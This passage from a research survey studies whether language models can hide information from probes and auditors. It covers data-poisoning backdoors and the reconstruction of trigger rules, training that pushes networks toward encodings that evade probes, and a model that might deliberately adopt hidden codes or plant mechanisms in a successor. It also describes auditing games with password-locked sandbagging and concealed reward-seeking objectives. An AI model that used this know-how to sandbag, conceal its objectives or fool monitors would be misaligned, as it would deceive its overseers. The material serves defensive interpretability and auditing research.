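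Worked steps give a network more information about a secret than the answers alone. Kaneko considers what a data-poisoning attacker can achieve without worked steps, by adding training examples that pair triggers with a response the attacker chooses. Let V be the secret rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels random inputs with V and gives the resulting sample S to a training procedure called Train. The rule may influence training only through these labels, so the network's design, its initial weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on it.

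Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the attacker's response to x, and 0 if it doesn't. Kaneko's lemma starts from the observation that

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a classifier for V, which the training run has learned from the labelled examples in S. If the model misses a fraction ε₁ of the triggers and gives the response to a fraction ε₀ of the other inputs, then h is wrong with probability

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0]

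For example, if half of the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 10% of them and responds wrongly to 5% of the rest, h is wrong 7.5% of the time. A defender can run the same procedure on any random sample of labelled examples as large as the attacker's and expect an equally good classifier.

An attacker can install V by training a model on examples only if V is efficiently learnable, because a successful installation would be an efficient method of learning it. In that case, the defender can reconstruct V with no more examples than the attacker needed.

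A secret key doesn't change this. A white-box defender can see a key in the system prompt or elsewhere in the input. A key in the weights must have come from the labels, so the lemma still applies. The lemma also covers poisoned preference data, which ranks one response above another, if someone could compute that data efficiently from labelled examples of the rule.

The same condition determines whether the lemma covers data that includes worked steps. For a noiseless parity, the defender can find the subset by Gaussian elimination and write out the steps, so the attacker has no advantage. But if a rule is hard to learn from labelled examples, only someone who knew the secret could write the steps, so data containing them would provide extra information about the rule that the lemma doesn't cover.

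### Installing and reconstructing secret rules

Kaneko tested the lemma on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Both secret rules multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the results and divide the total by 1,024. An input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

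In the easy rule, one secret position has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the rule only checks whether a single number is at least 512. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random. If the numbers and weights were single bits and the divisor were 2, the hard rule would be the parity of a random subset. As with parity, averages give a learner almost no guidance.

The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers with a fixed phrase, using data that was nine-tenths ordinary. The defender trained the same base model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples. Kaneko scored both on new inputs, half of them triggers, so a model that always gave the phrase would score 0.5. The ranges below cover the four models, each averaged over three runs.

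| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Attacker and defender improved together on the easy rule, but neither ever did better than guessing on the hard one. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified their own training examples of the hard rule with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, but they had memorised many individual cases without learning the rule.

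The hard rule is hard only for this kind of learner. Kaneko relates it to a standard cryptographic problem, learning with rounding, but 16 numbers is well below the size that cryptographers rely on. The failure after 10,000 triggers also doesn't prove that more training would fail, because Barak and colleagues saw networks memorise a small set of parity examples first and learn the parity much later. However, the theory on averages makes late success unlikely for the hard rule, because there are about 10⁴⁸ possible sets of weights.

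A second experiment used rules closer to published backdoors. An input counted as a trigger only if it contained all k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and defender each needed to reach 5% error, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. Their typical requirements rose together as k increased and never differed by more than one step. The attacker sometimes needed fewer examples than the defender but never more.

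Up to this point, the defender had been given correct labels. Kaneko then made the defender obtain them using Piccolo, an existing method that searches a backdoored model for strings likely to activate the backdoor. The defender used these strings to construct inputs and labelled each one by whether the suspect model gave the attacker's response. With one or two strings, the defender needed no extra examples. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The defender's learning method was the same throughout, so the increase came from the difficulty of obtaining good labelled examples.

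The third experiment used three backdoors from the literature, each designed to evade particular detectors. Their triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of word choice. The attacker's average accuracy on them was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. Evidently, a trigger that evades one detector can be quite easy for another learner to identify from labelled examples.

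### What reconstruction is worth, and other ways in

The lemma assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers and non-triggers. Half of the inputs in these tests were triggers, but a real attacker would make triggers rare. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access alone doesn't provide examples of triggers. In practice, a defender would get them by trying to provoke the model, or by investigating after the backdoor had caused harm.

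Even a perfect copy of the rule may not help the defender find a trigger. Anyone who has the delivered model and knows the attacker's chosen response can already use the model as a copy of the rule, because it gives that response when the rule applies. In the signature-based backdoor of 2022, anyone with the model can check a signature, but producing one requires the key. Kaneko's result is therefore useful mainly against an attacker who keeps producing new triggers, because a defender who has learned the rule from some of them can block the others.

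Reconstructing a rule is also a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor. The guarantee that an auditor can reconstruct a rule from as many examples as the model needed to learn it may be of little use for a capability that the model acquired from trillions of words, because an auditor fitting a probe may have only a few thousand labelled cases.

Labels are one of several routes by which a rule can enter a model. Kaneko names these others:

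- **The randomness used in training.** The white-box undetectable backdoor for random Fourier features depends on tampering with it.
- **Direct edits to the weights.** The signature-based backdoor of 2022 changes the model itself, and other researchers have built cryptographic checks directly into a transformer's weights.
- **Training inputs optimised against the key.** The choice of inputs can then carry information about the secret in addition to their labels.
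- **A secret supplied when the model runs.** A white-box defender can see everything in the input, so this gives no lasting protection.
- **An outside system that the model consults.** The secret then stays outside the model, and protecting against it is a matter of controlling the model's connections.

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these other routes, and no known poisoning attack uses them to achieve cryptographic hardness. A developer who controls the code, the random numbers and every change to the weights therefore has a good defence against the first two. For a company that receives a finished model, Kaneko's lemma rules out only a hard rule installed through labels.

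### Training against a probe

Training can favour an unreadable encoding even if nobody intends one. Suppose a developer wants a network to stop representing some property, such as an intention to deceive, and adds a probe to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × (a measure of the probe's success)

The number λ sets how much the probe counts. The network can lower the second term by no longer computing the property, as the developer hopes, but it can do so equally well by computing the property in a form that this probe misreads. If the property is useful for the task, keeping it in an altered form gives a lower total loss than dropping it.

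How much the network has to change the form of the information depends on the probe. A fixed linear probe on a layer of 4,096 activations responds to only one direction, so its penalty pushes the activations only along that direction. The network can move the information to other directions in the same layer, where a newly fitted linear probe would find it.

If the developer keeps refitting the linear probe during training, the network can't evade it by moving the information to another direction. It would have to make the average activations the same for both values of the property, which it can do by storing the property as the XOR of two directions. The bird-classification network learned a code of this general kind, but small nonlinear probes could still read it.

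Once the probe fails, its penalty no longer pushes the network toward harder codes. Harder codes also make the network less reliable. If a later layer independently misreads each bit 5% of the time, it gets the XOR of two bits right 90.5% of the time, but the parity of ten bits only 67% of the time. The lowest-loss code that defeats a particular probe is therefore likely to be only slightly too hard for that probe to read, and a somewhat different probe should often be able to read it. This argument about what the loss rewards is plausible, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent will find such a code.

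The argument weakens if the developer replaces each defeated probe with a stronger one and continues training. Training against each new probe rewards a slightly harder code, so the sequence of probes could act as a curriculum. Gatmiry and colleagues showed that a network can learn a parity gradually when it can't learn it all at once. The parts of the network that write and read the code also train together, so they can change it in small steps and remain compatible. A probe has to learn the current code without this joint training, usually from much less data.

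Kaneko's lemma can't settle whether training can produce such encodings, because it compares two learners that have equivalent examples of the same rule. The backdoors in the third experiment suggest that evading one detector doesn't make information hard to recover by other means. But human designers made those backdoors, and the defender reconstructed them from labelled inputs without trying to read the activations. The practical lesson for developers is to keep some probes out of training, so that training puts no pressure on the network to evade them.

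### Deliberate adoption by a model

A capable model might not need to discover a hard code by gradient descent, because it could have learned about parity and encryption from textbooks. *The subset parity learning problem* similarly argues that an advanced language model that was simply given labelled examples might work out a large secret subset by mathematical reasoning, even though gradient updates on the same examples could not teach it the subset. The limits of gradient descent are therefore less reassuring if models reason well enough.

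A model can know about a code without having layers that use it. Its activations follow from its weights and its input, and it doesn't set its own weights, so reasoning about encryption in words would not cause its middle layers to start encrypting anything.

A model could instead carry out a code step by step in its written reasoning, as Tsilivis and colleagues' models did with the running parity. An auditor could see that text and might notice that it made no sense. The model would also need a key, which would have to be in the text or the weights.

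A model might also influence its own training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns more reward, so if a model sometimes used a code on purpose and this raised its score, training would make it use the code more often. In the parity experiments, this process lengthened responses from one symbol to 50. But if the model almost never produced a complicated code correctly, the code would almost never earn a reward, which is also why reinforcement learning failed on the chain of parities. A model that planned ahead could begin with something simpler, but it would have to keep to the plan while training changed its weights.

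A model with permission to write training code or change weights would have more options, including some that Kaneko's lemma doesn't rule out. It could plant a mechanism in itself or in a successor, much as a human attacker would. The main defense is ordinary security, such as restricting who can change the training code and keeping records that the model can't alter.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would choose to hide anything. Researchers chose the parity networks' tasks, and an attacker chose the rules that Kaneko's models learned. The experiments do show that transformers can compute parities over ten or more secret bits once somebody supplies the steps or a suitable order of problems, which weakens one argument that a model couldn't hide information this way. To adopt such an encoding deliberately, a model would have to supply the steps or the order itself and also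 keep the result unreadable, which neither Huang and colleagues nor Gatmiry and colleagues tried to do.

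## How trained language models represent combinations of features

Unlike the networks in the parity experiments, ordinary language models learn only to predict text, but at least one of them still makes the parity of two features easy to read. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that when linear probes can read two yes-or-no features in a language model, they can often also read the XOR (parity) of the two, even if the model has no obvious use for it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought this couldn't be right and tried to refute it, but in January 2024 his experiments supported Shah.

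### Marks's experiments

Marks used Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B and 3,000 short statements about the locations of cities. Half were plain, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and half were negated. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement then had three features: whether it began with Alice, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded the activations of layer 14 at the final full stop, fitted linear probes to 80% of the statements and tested them on the others.

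The layer has 5,120 activations, so a linear probe can fit almost any labels for 2,400 training statements, and only its accuracy on held-out statements is informative. Held-out accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect for the XORs Marks tried, including "begins with Alice" XOR "contains not". A linear probe with access to only the two separate features could have reached at most 75%, the limit for any linear classifier on two-bit XOR.

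He got the same result when he moved the names to the end of the statements. He also tried random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed", a pair of features whose XOR seems useless for predicting anything. In another test, he subtracted the plain statements' average activations from each plain statement's activations, and did the same for the negated statements. Linear probes could then no longer detect the word "not", but they could still read its XOR with each of the other two features.

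The finding doesn't hold everywhere. Another researcher tested a different model on 100,000 Amazon reviews, each labelled Alice or Bob, and looked for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the separate features scored above 90%, but the XOR probe never scored above 75% at any layer. A probe could reach 75% even if the model didn't represent the XOR at all. The researcher described the result as preliminary.

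### Why readable XORs are surprising

One reason for surprise is the number of XORs. If a model exposed the XOR of every pair of features it exposed, it would also have to expose XORs of XORs, and so the parity of every subset of features. Three features have four subsets of two or more, but 100 features have about 10³⁰.

Marks was also puzzled that linear probes work as well as they do on new kinds of data. Suppose an auditor wants to detect feature a, and an unrelated feature b happens to be 0 in all the training examples. Then a XOR b equals a throughout the training data, and the probe will use both a and the XOR. Suppose also that the layer stores a at −1 or +1 along one direction and the XOR at −s or +s along a perpendicular direction. Logistic regression gives the two directions weights in the ratio 1 to s. When b is 0, their contributions sum to ±(1 + s²). When b is 1, the XOR is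 reversed and the score shrinks to ±(1 − s²).

If the XOR varies as strongly as the feature, s is 1 and the score is 0, so the probe does no better than chance on the new data. But a truth probe that Marks trained on the Alice statements worked well on the Bob statements.

Part of the answer is that the XORs vary less than the plain features. In Marks's data, "not" and the names lay along the first and third principal components, which are among the directions in which the activations vary most. The XOR of the two became visible only from about the sixth component onwards. A weak XOR makes the probe less accurate but still usable. With s = ½, the score falls from 1.25 to 0.75 when b changes. If the activations also contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, the probe's accuracy falls from 98.7% to 91%. Marks noted that this doesn't explain why the plain features should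 vary more.

### Useful or incidental

A model doesn't need a dedicated XOR mechanism for the XOR to be readable. With a and b equal to 0 or 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2 × (a AND b)

so a linear probe that can read both features needs only some trace of whether they occur together. Lift one corner of the square formed by the four combinations slightly out of its plane, and the points form a thin tetrahedron, which a flat surface can divide into any two pairs.

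Shah thought models might compute some XORs because they are useful. A statement containing "not" is true exactly when the same statement without it is false, so combining "not" with other features would help a model handle negation. An XOR of "true" and "banana" seems less likely to be useful. Another participant in the discussion suggested that early layers compute many combinations, most of which go unused, because they have no information about which ones later layers will need. If so, the unused XORs should disappear from networks trained to be sparse, but no one in the discussion tested this.

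Other explanations treat the XORs as by-products. The simplest is that any deep nonlinear network will produce them by chance. Marks tested this by shuffling the entries within each of LLaMA's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the general statistics of the weights. Probes could still read the names and the word "not", but they failed to read the XOR of the two. Another researcher passed random inputs through ten untrained ReLU blocks, and the XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

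These results fit better if the probe is picking up by-products of learned computation. Each attention head in a transformer moves information between positions in the text and has a fixed amount of attention to distribute. A head that helps record both features will therefore contribute less to one when the other is present, and the probe can use this small difference. Marks gave most weight to a related idea, in which the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with "both a and b", and the probe adds them up. He was unsure, because it seemed odd to him that enough such features would exist for an arbitrary pair.

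A later experiment on a small network shows how an XOR can come free with other computations. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU units on 100 yes-or-no inputs, of which exactly three were on at a time. A linear readout had to produce the AND of every pair. Each unit ended up giving every input one of two weights, typically around 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups: A weights both positively, C weights both negatively, and B1 and B2 have one weight of each sign. Ignoring the other inputs, their typical responses are:

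| Inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | AND: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | XOR: (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model was not trained to compute an XOR, but a different weighting of the same four groups produces one. Reading the XOR takes weights of up to 13.3, while reading a single input takes weights of at most 4. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so Newgas concludes that a probe will tend to learn a single input rather than the XOR, although some penalties can reverse this. This would help to explain why probes often still work when the data changes. The error also grows quickly with the number of inputs combined, as Shah had predicted for incidental XORs.

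The toy network doesn't establish what happens in language models. Newgas saw a similar pattern with the first layer frozen at random values, which seems to conflict with Marks's result for the shuffled model. The results may differ because Newgas's inputs go straight into a wide layer, while LLaMA has to carry information from several words to the final full stop before combining it.

Readability alone can't show which explanation is right. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines a transformer that receives three numbers, N, B and D, for a task with an exact formula that uses Bᴰ and N/Bᴰ as intermediate steps. Linear probes predicted these two quantities from the activations with R² values of 1.00 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. But probes could already read such intermediate quantities to a substantial degree in copies of the network that had never been trained. Finding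 out whether a language model uses an XOR would require changing it in the activations.

### What this means for auditors

If a layer exposes XORs of arbitrary pairs of features, storing a secret as the XOR of two features hides very little. An auditor with labelled examples of the secret can find the XOR's direction by fitting an ordinary linear probe, without knowing which two features are involved. The Amazon reviews show that an auditor can't count on this for every pair, but a small nonlinear probe would find the remaining XORs if the two features themselves are readable.

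The same XORs make linear probes less trustworthy. An auditor might train a deception probe entirely on artificial test conversations. In that data, "deceptive" is indistinguishable from "deceptive XOR in a real conversation", and a probe that relies partly on the XOR will be weaker after deployment. Marks saw this kind of failure when he trained truth probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. They did much worse than when he moved them from Alice to Bob. Including both values of b in the training data solves the problem for b, but no dataset can vary every feature a model represents, so auditors have to hope that the remaining XORs are weak.

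XORs can also make a probe look better than it is. Marks describes a prompt with a film review and a claim that the review is positive or negative. The claim tends to be right when words like "great" in the review match the label "positive". A probe can detect that match through the XOR of two word-level features, so it may score well on a small model that has no general representation of truth.

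### How many parities a layer can expose

When there are many features, no layer of realistic size can expose all of their parities to probes. The proof represents a collection of probes as a table of numbers and applies a theorem about such tables.

Suppose that a layer of width d responds to n bits, and that all 2ⁿ combinations of them can occur. Let h(x) be the activations when the bits are x. If a linear probe can read the parity of some subset S of the bits without error, there are weights w_S and a constant c_S such that the score

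w_S · h(x) + c_S

is positive for every x with even parity on S and negative for every x with odd parity. Now write down the scores of the probes for all subsets, with a row for each subset and a column for each input. The table has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, but a short list of d + 1 numbers describes each row (the weights and the constant), and another list of d + 1 numbers describes each column (the activations and a 1). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the score. In the language of linear algebra, the table's rank is at most d + 1.

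The sign rank of a pattern of pluses and minuses is the lowest rank that any table with those signs can have. So d + 1 must be at least the sign rank of the parity pattern. Jürgen Forster proved that a pattern with N rows and N columns has a sign rank of at least N/‖A‖, where A is the table of +1s and −1s and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Any two parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the rows of A are perpendicular to one another, and ‖A‖ is √N. With N = 2ⁿ, this gives

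d + 1 ≥ 2^(n/2)

Let k = d + 1. Forster rescales the lists and changes coordinates so that every row list and column list has length 1 and the column lists are spread evenly over all k dimensions. This doesn't change any signs. (If the column lists are in a special position, a tiny adjustment fixes that first.) The squared scores in each row then add up to N/k. No score is larger than 1 in size, so the sizes add up to at least N/k per row and N²/k in the whole table. Because the scores have the same signs as A, this total is at most ‖A‖ × N, or N√N. Therefore N²/k ≤ N√N, and k ≥ √N.

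For a width of 4,096, the largest n that satisfies the inequality is 24, since 2^12 is 4,096 and 2^12.5 is about 5,793. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations per layer, which is still below 5,793, so its limit is also 24. Doubling the width raises the limit by only two bits.

The true limit for a layer of width 4,096 may be lower than the 24 bits that Forster's theorem allows. Giving every parity of 12 bits its own direction takes 4,095 directions. A more compact arrangement for two bits places three of the four combinations at the corners of a triangle and the fourth inside it, so that a line in the plane can separate the points by either bit or by their XOR. Multiplying seven copies of this arrangement together handles 14 bits with 2,187 numbers per input. Forster's theorem does not settle whether the layer could represent 15 to 24 bits this way.

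The same proof applies to any selection of m parities and gives d + 1 ≥ √m for a layer of width d. Linear probes can therefore read at most about 16.8 million parities without error from a layer of width 4,096, however many bits there are. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ parities of ten bits chosen from 100, so the probes could read at most about one in a million of them. There are far fewer pairs, and the layer has room for a separate direction for each of 90 bits and each of their 4,005 pairwise XORs.

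This is consistent with *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), which proves that a layer can store exponentially many features in a form that linear probes can read. Newgas explains that storing more features than there are dimensions depends on only a few being active at once, so that they seldom interfere. Parities of independent bits don't meet this condition, because about half of them equal 1 on any input.

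XORs of arbitrary features can therefore be commonly readable only when they combine few features. The theorem covers probes that never err on independent bits, so it may not apply to probes that are often but not always right. It also doesn't particularly help a model hide a parity. Most parities are unreadable because the network has never computed them, and if it did compute one, the layer would have ample room to store the result along its own direction.

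### Features that need more than one direction

Linear probes look for a single direction, but some features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for irreducible multi-dimensional features. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible, since the two can vary independently.

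Their method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary of directions. They grouped similar directions and examined the activations that each group describes. In both models, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months. The models also use these circles. When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B work out which day falls a certain number of days after another, changing the activation's position on the circle changes the answer.

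A linear probe restricted to the plane of the circle can identify Friday or the weekend, because a straight line can cut off any run of neighbouring days. A nonlinear probe could also easily separate Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday from the other three days, but the linear probe can't, because the two groups alternate around most of the circle.

Engels and colleagues note that their circles are still linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, encode an item's position in concentric layers, so that distance from the centre carries information. The survey also warns that evidence that one feature is represented linearly is not evidence that another is. Networks evidently adopt codes that a single direction can't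 capture, even without any pressure to hide information. Researchers found these codes because the patterns were simple and the available tools could detect them.

### A shared internal format

A more general tool might find information without an auditor having to choose a feature to look for in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes one called the "Jacobian lens". For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in a layer's activations. A small change along that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. To find these directions, the lens averages the derivatives of the final layer's activations with respect to the earlier layer's over 1,000 ordinary prompts, then applies the model's own conversion from activations to words. The averaging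 picks out what the model is disposed to say whatever the current prompt.

On any input, only about 25 of these word directions are strongly active. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the activations that such small combinations can describe. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the J-space to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control, such as planning a shopping trip, in contrast to the circuits that adjust their posture.

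The researchers then split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they used it to swap one concept for another, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength had this effect in 5% of trials, and the effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space later. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

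A shared format like this makes some private encodings less likely. Many parts of the network read and write it, so a fact stored there is available for whatever the task requires. A fact in a private code would need its own encoder and decoders, which training would have to maintain for that code alone. A plan would be especially hard to keep private if the model had to combine it with new information over many steps, and the Anthropic results suggest that this kind of reasoning depends heavily on the J-space.

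The argument is much weaker for information with a single use. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and the model clearly uses what lies outside it. When the model continued a story written in the past tense, it chose past-tense words even though "past" did not appear in the lens. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place. A check for a trigger needs only one mechanism to recognise the input and one to respond, so a format that the whole network can read would help little.

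The lens's design could also make it miss a private code. It identifies directions by their average effect on ordinary prompts, so a direction that mattered on one input in a million would almost certainly not affect an average over 1,000 prompts. It covers only concepts that correspond to single vocabulary items, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. It also assumes that a word's direction has its usual meaning, so if a model used "orange" internally to stand for something else, the result would be readable but misleading.

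### What observation cannot rule out

Failing to find a hidden code is evidence only against codes that the search would probably have found. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model is equally likely to have no hidden code, a code that linear probes would detect 90% of the time, or an encrypted code that they would never detect. If the probes find nothing, the probability of the detectable code falls from 33% to about 5%, while the probabilities of the encrypted code and of no code each rise to about 48%. More linear probing could not distinguish between those last two possibilities.

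The published record has a similar bias toward readable features. Researchers usually start with a feature they can name and label, and a paper that reports a clean direction or circle is easier to write than one that reports a null result. The long list of readable features found so far shows that they are common, but not what share of a model's information they make up, because nobody has a complete list of a model's features to compare it with.

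These observations give some reason to expect readable encodings in models that have had no pressure to hide anything. Pairwise XORs often have their own direction, curved features lie in low-dimensional subspaces, and calculations that the model doesn't write out pass through intermediate steps that correspond to words. Training against a probe, or a deliberate attacker, could make encodings harder to read. To measure how often a search would miss a hidden encoding, researchers need models in which they already know what someone has hidden.

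## Whether probes and auditors find what was hidden in test models

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small network of this kind as a puzzle. An existing language encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and five more layers use them to predict eight yes-or-no features of the text, such as whether it asks a question or mentions food, a person or a country. The network predicts each feature correctly more than 95% of the time. At the second layer, which has 64 activations, linear probes can read seven of the features but not the eighth. Solvers had to identify the eighth feature and explain how the layer stores it.

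### A feature folded around another

The odd feature was whether the text mentions a country. In one published solution, linear probes detected it with an accuracy of 0.99 at the first layer, 0.43 at the second and 0.96 at the third. A small nonlinear probe detected it at the second layer with an accuracy of 0.96. The later layers receive only the second layer's activations, so those activations had to contain the information in some form.

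The layer stores food and country along the same direction. The positions below are made up to illustrate this.

| The text mentions | Position along the direction | Position squared |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | +3 | 9 |
| Food and a country | +1 | 1 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

The sign of the position gives the food feature, and its distance from zero gives the country feature. Texts with and without a country both have an average position of 0, so a linear probe for country has no difference in averages to fit. Squaring the position separates the two groups.

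This is the XOR problem again. A lower position indicates a country in texts that mention food, while a higher position indicates one in texts that don't. The solver reversed the sign of the position for one of these two groups, and a linear rule then identified the country texts with an accuracy of 0.93.

A second solver reached the same conclusion after first testing simple explanations. It tried 63 XOR, AND and OR combinations of two other labels, and the best matched the country label only 51% of the time, so the XOR is in how the activations are arranged, not in what the features mean. Country texts didn't cluster around a single centre either. A probe that could use squares and products of the eight main components of the activations reached an AUROC of 0.973, and its most important axis lay close to the food direction. The squared position along the food direction alone gave an AUROC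 of 0.976.

The first solver also tried to build a feature that was harder to find. This failed within an ordinary layer, where a linear probe on the whole layer still scored 0.93. In another attempt, linear probes did no better than guessing when they saw only the two coordinates reserved for the feature, but the feature was still detectable from the full set of activations. Whether linear probes can read a feature therefore depends on which activations they receive.

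The puzzle was much easier than a real audit. Solvers knew that exactly one of eight named features was unusual, and they had labels for all eight. The code also combined only two features. A layer of 64 activations has 2,080 squares and pairwise products, and a probe can use all of them at once. If each activation held one bit, a parity of ten bits would require a product of ten activations, and there are about 150 billion such products.

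### What a stronger probe can prove

A stronger probe may work out the answer itself. If a layer stores two bits, a nonlinear probe can output their XOR perfectly whether or not the network ever computed it. A linear probe's success is stronger evidence that the network computed the answer. Suppose the input is a very large number and a linear probe reads the last digit of its smallest prime factor. A weighted sum can't factor numbers, so the network must have done nearly all of the computation.

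John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these labels from a language model's activations. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Popular probes for grammar were not very selective, so their high accuracy was weaker evidence about the model than it appeared.

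Control tasks discourage overpowered probes, but they can also lead an auditor to reject a correct finding. In the two-bit example, there are 16 ways to label the four combinations. A nonlinear probe that can read the XOR can fit all 16, so it scores 100% on both the real task and any random labelling, and its selectivity is zero. Its selectivity would still be zero if the network had computed the XOR and relied on it. An auditor who trusted only selective probes would discard the kind of probe needed to read a nonlinear code.

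Interventions show more directly whether the network uses what a probe reads. The auditor changes only what the probe reads, then runs the remaining layers. The first solver of the puzzle isolated a single coordinate at the second layer and replaced its value with the one from another text. The network's output flipped, so the later layers were using that coordinate. If the output doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the network ignores the information, because it may hold another copy elsewhere.

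Interventions can also find things that probes cannot. Suppose a network's answer depends on the parity of ten bits out of 100, and the auditor knows where the layer stores each of the 100 bits but not which ten matter. Flipping a bit changes the answer if it is one of the ten and has no effect otherwise, so the auditor can identify all ten with 100 flips, even though there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible subsets. The limits on learning from averages don't apply here, because the auditor chooses what the later layers receive.

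The test works only if the model's answer changes with the parity on inputs the auditor can run. It fails on a digital signature check, because flipping one bit of an invalid signature almost always leaves it invalid.

McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Chameleons* that training can teach language models to lower the accuracy of activation probes, including probes not used in the training.

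That finding doesn't show how hard the information is to recover. A probe can fail because the information has moved to other directions, because it has become fainter, or because the network has stopped computing it. None of these involves a hard computation, and the easiest way to defeat a probe is probably a code only slightly too hard for it. To argue that a code is computationally hard, researchers would need a reason to think that every efficient reader fails. At the least, they would have to try readers that don't learn by gradient descent, such as Gaussian elimination or the bit-flipping test.

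### Human teams looking for planted behaviour

An auditor of a language model usually has neither labels nor a list of eight candidates. Samuel Marks and his colleagues tested auditors under more realistic conditions in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, so its failure doesn't show which of these it needed more.

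Auditors did much worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with partners and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five language models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability unless they received a password. Such deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, could make a model appear less dangerous than it is. The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to cause false alarms. A blue team had the weights of all five and had to say which were sandbagging.

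In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running linear probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It judged all three honest models to be sandbaggers, and the only model it would have deployed was a sandbagger. Its one correct classification, of the other sandbagger, rested partly on the mistaken belief, held with 92% confidence, that the model was underperforming on a reasoning test. The team was 75% confident that this model was underperforming on the hacking exercises, which it was.

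The probes did better than the transcripts. They indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but they also responded to one of the planted habits, an overuse of double negatives. The team couldn't tell the true alarms from the false ones, so it didn't rely on the probes.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagger on one correct answer from a test was enough to restore its full performance on that test. The team caught the sandbagger it had missed, but became less sure of the other one and ended with two correct classifications out of five. Calling every model a sandbagger would have given the same score. Some honest models also improved after training, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that this kind of training removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects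 it. They caution that models with simple passwords may be easier to restore than models that underperform for their own reasons.

### Automated auditors

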